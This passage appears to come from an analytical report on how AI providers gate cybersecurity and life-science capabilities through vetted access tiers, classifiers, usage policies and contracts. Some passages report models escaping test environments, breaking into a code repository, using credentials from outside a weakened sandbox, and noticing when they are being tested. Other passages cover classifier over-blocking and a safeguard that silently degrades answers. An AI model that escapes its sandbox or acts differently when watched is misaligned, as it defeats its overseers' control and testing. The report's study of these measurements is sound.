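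Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, while Claude Mythos is for vetted customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on 1 September, calls them two configurations of the same model. Version 5.2, which was out by 10 November, keeps the arrangement. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable. If they flag a request for, say, penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses), an older Claude model answers instead. The same happens with most requests about biology research.

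OpenAI uses a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, customers could use Astra at launch for defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked them from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Vetted security workers can apply to Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general-purpose models, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security research.

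The other three schemes depend more on contract terms than on technical controls. Usage policies set extra conditions for high-risk uses. Anthropic's, for example, requires professional review for consumer advice. An archived version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Meta's licence for the published weights of Llama 3.1 forbids certain uses, but anyone who has a copy can run the model without Meta's knowledge.

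| Scheme | Deployments covered | Assumptions | Guarantee | Evidence | If something fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Everything built on a model, sorted by the model's capability and type of release | Developers of each product assess its particular risks | None | Recommends internal and outside tests of the model | The provider restricts, suspends or retires the model |
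| Claude Fable and Mythos | Fable: general use. Mythos: vetted security and life-science work | For Mythos: a verified organisation, a description of its work and security controls | No promised error rate | Anthropic's own tests and outside tests of the model and its safeguards | Vetted customers can ask for a review of a wrongful block |
| GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak | Astra: general use without advanced cyber functions. Daybreak: authorised security work | For Daybreak: verified identity, secure accounts, monitoring and legal attestations | No promised error rate | OpenAI's tests of how often models complete requests and stay within scope | The programme's announcement names no remedy |
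| High-risk rules in Anthropic's usage policy | Consumer advice in areas such as law, healthcare and insurance | A qualified professional reviews the output | None | None for the particular use | Customers report bad output; Anthropic can suspend those who break the rules |
| Government terms in Anthropic's usage policy | Work within the customer's mission and legal authority | The customer keeps to the agreed restrictions | None in the policy | In the Pentagon's case, its own tests | Depends on the contract |
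| Llama 3.1 | Any use that the licence permits | The integrator tests and tunes the model for its product | None; the licence disclaims warranties | Meta's published test results | The integrator bears the loss |

### Screening customers rather than deployments

The assumptions in most rows describe the customer, but Partnership on AI's scheme does not sort by customer at all. A provider that follows the guidance can treat a firm that drafts birthday messages the same as one that suggests drug doses if both use the same model through the same API.

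In Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the checklist for the most capable models behind an API calls for providers to give integrators clear documentation of appropriate uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk and safe development practices. A provider could meet that item with tested conditions for each deployment class, or with only a page that recommends appropriate oversight. The checklist also recommends a written safety case, but that case explains why the model is safe enough to develop, while a hospital needs an argument about its summaries. The website acknowledges this gap at least for narrow models, describing further risk evaluation by application developers as still important.

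Anthropic's screening for security work is more detailed. Its Cyber Verification Program, open only to paying customers, had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic (2026) divided it into three. Applicants give details of themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to the security controls for the tier they want. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, according to Anthropic's support page. Members of Project Glasswing, the small group that received the first Mythos model in April, move to the Specialized Access tier (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

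These checks are a sensible way to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, and they correspond to the strong assumptions of a tiered contract. They don't establish whether an analyst reads each finding or an agent acts on it at once, and an error rate depends on that.

OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in controlled environments without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, to test those environments' boundaries regularly, and to specify which systems the model may touch. An assessor could check all of this, but OpenAI presents it as best practice and attaches no promise to it. The same list could serve as the assumptions of a contract for agents if each item had a tested rate beside it.

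Screening by customer also causes trouble for integrators. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's user forum, a user reported that Claude kept blocking their prompts and that Anthropic had sent them back to Cursor to ask for verification. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to Enterprise teams first. A security team may therefore qualify for wider access and still not get it through the product it uses.

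Claude Security is a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. It runs on Mythos, but the customer receives only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and a person must approve each fix, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. It refuses requests to carry out attacks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. In effect, Anthropic relies on its control of the deployment instead of checking the customer.

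Claude Security is thus close to a single deployment class, and its provider could test it as one. In a related result, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, missing about 190. A customer cannot tell from this how many of the product's reports will be false alarms, or how often a suggested patch will break something else.

### Published rates and what an integrator can do with them

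Providers of access tiers do publish some figures on how their models behave. The best example comes from GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI opened to selected Daybreak Red customers in November. OpenAI tested whether the model would exploit services outside the scope its instructions allowed. It stayed within scope in 99.93 per cent of tests without a deployment prompt and in 100 per cent with one, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Without a prompt, its predecessor stayed within scope in 94.49 per cent of tests, so it went outside about once in 18.

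This is a counterexample to the view that access schemes only settle who may use what. It has a defined behaviour, a measured rate, and a condition that an integrator can satisfy by showing that the prompt is in place. If OpenAI promised that rate to Daybreak Red customers, the result would be an assume-guarantee contract.

OpenAI has reported a test result, though, which is weaker than a promise about anyone's deployment. The perfect score is also hard to interpret without a sample size. If every test counted equally, a result of 99.93 per cent implies at least about 1,330 tests. By the rule of three, 1,330 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 440, which may be too high for an agent that runs thousands of scans a week. More tests would support a lower rate. An integrator should also ask how closely the tests resemble the training. According to The Vanguard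 USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), earlier OpenAI models had escaped their test environments and broken into a code repository, and the new model's training included a simulation of that incident.

OpenAI's August figures on refusals are also useful for comparing tiers. The company wrote advanced security requests, such as to develop a chain of exploits, and counted how often each model responded.

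| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A team that does this kind of work can see that Blue would barely help it. OpenAI recommends Blue for other tasks, such as analysing malware, which the test does not measure. A model can also complete a request badly, and a more restricted product is not better at everything. In another OpenAI test, which scored how well models found and reported vulnerabilities, the more restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports.

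Anthropic's figures on blocked requests are harder to use. At the June launch of version 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions in which the safeguards stepped in at less than 5 per cent. With version 5.1, the company expected about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions. Version 5.2 then brought about 55 per cent fewer blocks than 5.1. An integrator might multiply these and conclude that a block now occurs in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions:

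5% × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.9%.

The calculation is wrong because the figures measure different things. The 5 per cent is the share of sessions in which any safeguard acted. The 60 per cent applies only to cybersecurity, in sessions of the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes that figure in one place as a fall in false positives and in another as a fall in all interventions, which would include correct ones. The 55 per cent comes from early testing in three of Anthropic's own applications, so an integrator using the API cannot assume it applies to its product.

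The average would mislead many integrators anyway. A travel agency's chatbot may never trigger the biology classifier, while a tool that summarises laboratory reports may trigger it all day. Anthropic says the biology safeguards now trigger 85 per cent less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than they did when Fable 5 launched, but Fable 5.1 still passes questions about life-science research to other models.

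The switch to a second model matters more to an integrator than the wording of a refusal. The second model may answer well, but the integrator's tests of Fable don't show whether it will. On a computer-use test among Anthropic's own benchmarks, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. An integrator should therefore test its product with the safeguards on and log which model produced each answer.

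At the June launch, Anthropic told users whenever another model took over. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported, however, that one safeguard made the model less useful to people who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, without notifying them. An integrator could not have logged when this safeguard was applied.

Anthropic also measured how often its models break out of a restricted environment (a sandbox). Its testers deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary deployment, where most tasks can be solved without escaping. Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models expressed suspicion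 of being tested more often than its other recent models, which it says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

The comparison between versions is still valuable, because an integrator whose agents can change files has good reason to care whether it is running 5.1 or 5.2. Some offers make it hard to control which version runs. On its *Daybreak Red* page, OpenAI offers the tier's models under a name that ends in "latest", with GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default. If OpenAI changes the default, a customer that uses this name gets a different model without changing its own product.

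The evidence so far supports a modified version of the hypothesis. Providers do give customers some information about model behaviour, and more in cybersecurity than one might expect. But they publish the figures as news about a model, and none of the schemes in the table turns them into a rate that an integrator may rely on for a described deployment.

### Remedies when the model fails the customer

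Under its current *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a customer suspected of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or terminate the customer's access. The policy adds that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

When the safeguards or the model are at fault, the customer can mostly just report the problem. In a letter about its verification programme, Anthropic (2026) directs customers who suspect a false positive to a form and promises to review the specific block. In the archived policy, it asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful output by email or with a button in the product. These channels help Anthropic improve its models, but they don't compensate the insurer in the earlier example for the cost of a harmful letter.

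Providers, and sometimes governments, also control whether the service continues. On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because of a US export control directive. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An integrator that had measured the refusal rate before the suspension would have had to measure it again.

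With Llama 3.1, by contrast, Meta can end the licence of a company that breaks its terms, but it cannot remove the model from that company's servers. Partnership on AI notes that developers who publish weights effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with them. This is a serious weakness if the model proves dangerous, but it helps an integrator that wants its test results to stay valid. Llama 3.1 comes with the weakest promise of the six schemes, but it is also the only model among them that its supplier cannot change.

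Terms for regulated sectors can include firm obligations that do not cover accuracy. Under US health privacy law, a hospital needs a written agreement with any supplier that handles patient data on its behalf, and the supplier must protect that data. If a model misreads a dose in a patient's record, the supplier has not broken this agreement. A product can therefore be suitable for health data without anyone having tested its medical answers.

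In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over what the assistants produce, and to pay any resulting judgments or settlements. Customers must have used the content filters and other safeguards built into the product, which they can do and prove. Microsoft can price this legal risk across many customers more easily than it could price wrong answers in thousands of different products. Still, the promise shows that a large provider will accept financial responsibility for a general-purpose product's output when customers worry enough about a particular harm.

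OpenAI may be producing more specific evidence in private. On its partner page for Daybreak, OpenAI offers companies help from its engineers to build and validate security products, including their safeguards and controls. A partner could get tests of its own deployment, which is what an integrator most needs. Other integrators would benefit only if the partner or OpenAI published the results.

### What customers accept and what they pay

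Customers have shown they will accept verification. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos by early June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak. These customers wanted a capability they could not get from the same provider without applying. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security firm may accept conditions for such an advantage that an insurer would refuse for a letter-writing tool.

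Vetted customers don't pay a higher list price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a token being a short piece of text. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports the same price for Fable 5.2. The two versions of the original release also cost the same, at $10 and $50. The customer's staff do have extra work, because they have to prepare the application and maintain the security controls. OpenAI, for instance, has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Because Anthropic charges nothing more for the restricted version and sells no guarantee with either, its prices are no guide to what an integrator would pay for a tested error rate.

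Customers objected to data retention more than the technical debate would suggest. In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect new attacks. iTnews pointed out that companies in regulated industries often have to opt out of retention, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations that had done so. By September the company had worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, and eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention until the system was ready. Anthropic presented the change as a response to customer feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Business customers can therefore get a provider to change its conditions within about three months if those conditions keep them from buying.

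Blocked requests drew complaints too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers met high refusal rates across the leading models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. His business benefits when customers use several models, so his remark is weak evidence of how many would leave Claude. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

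These complaints support the commercial argument against forbidding uses, but they have little bearing on narrow guarantees, which don't block any uses. No scheme in the table has yet tested the argument properly by combining broad permission with a precise guarantee for a few classes.

The most useful figures are not public. Anthropic and OpenAI have published exact or approximate participant numbers, but not how many organisations applied, were turned down, or gave up during the process. There is also no public count of customers who left because of blocks, or breakdown of revenue by tier. A provider could collect the most important figure itself by choosing one class, such as reviewed drafting, testing it thoroughly, and offering existing customers the same model at the current price without a guarantee or at a higher price with one. The share who chose the guarantee, and the surcharge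 they accepted, would be the first direct evidence of what checkable assurance is worth to them.
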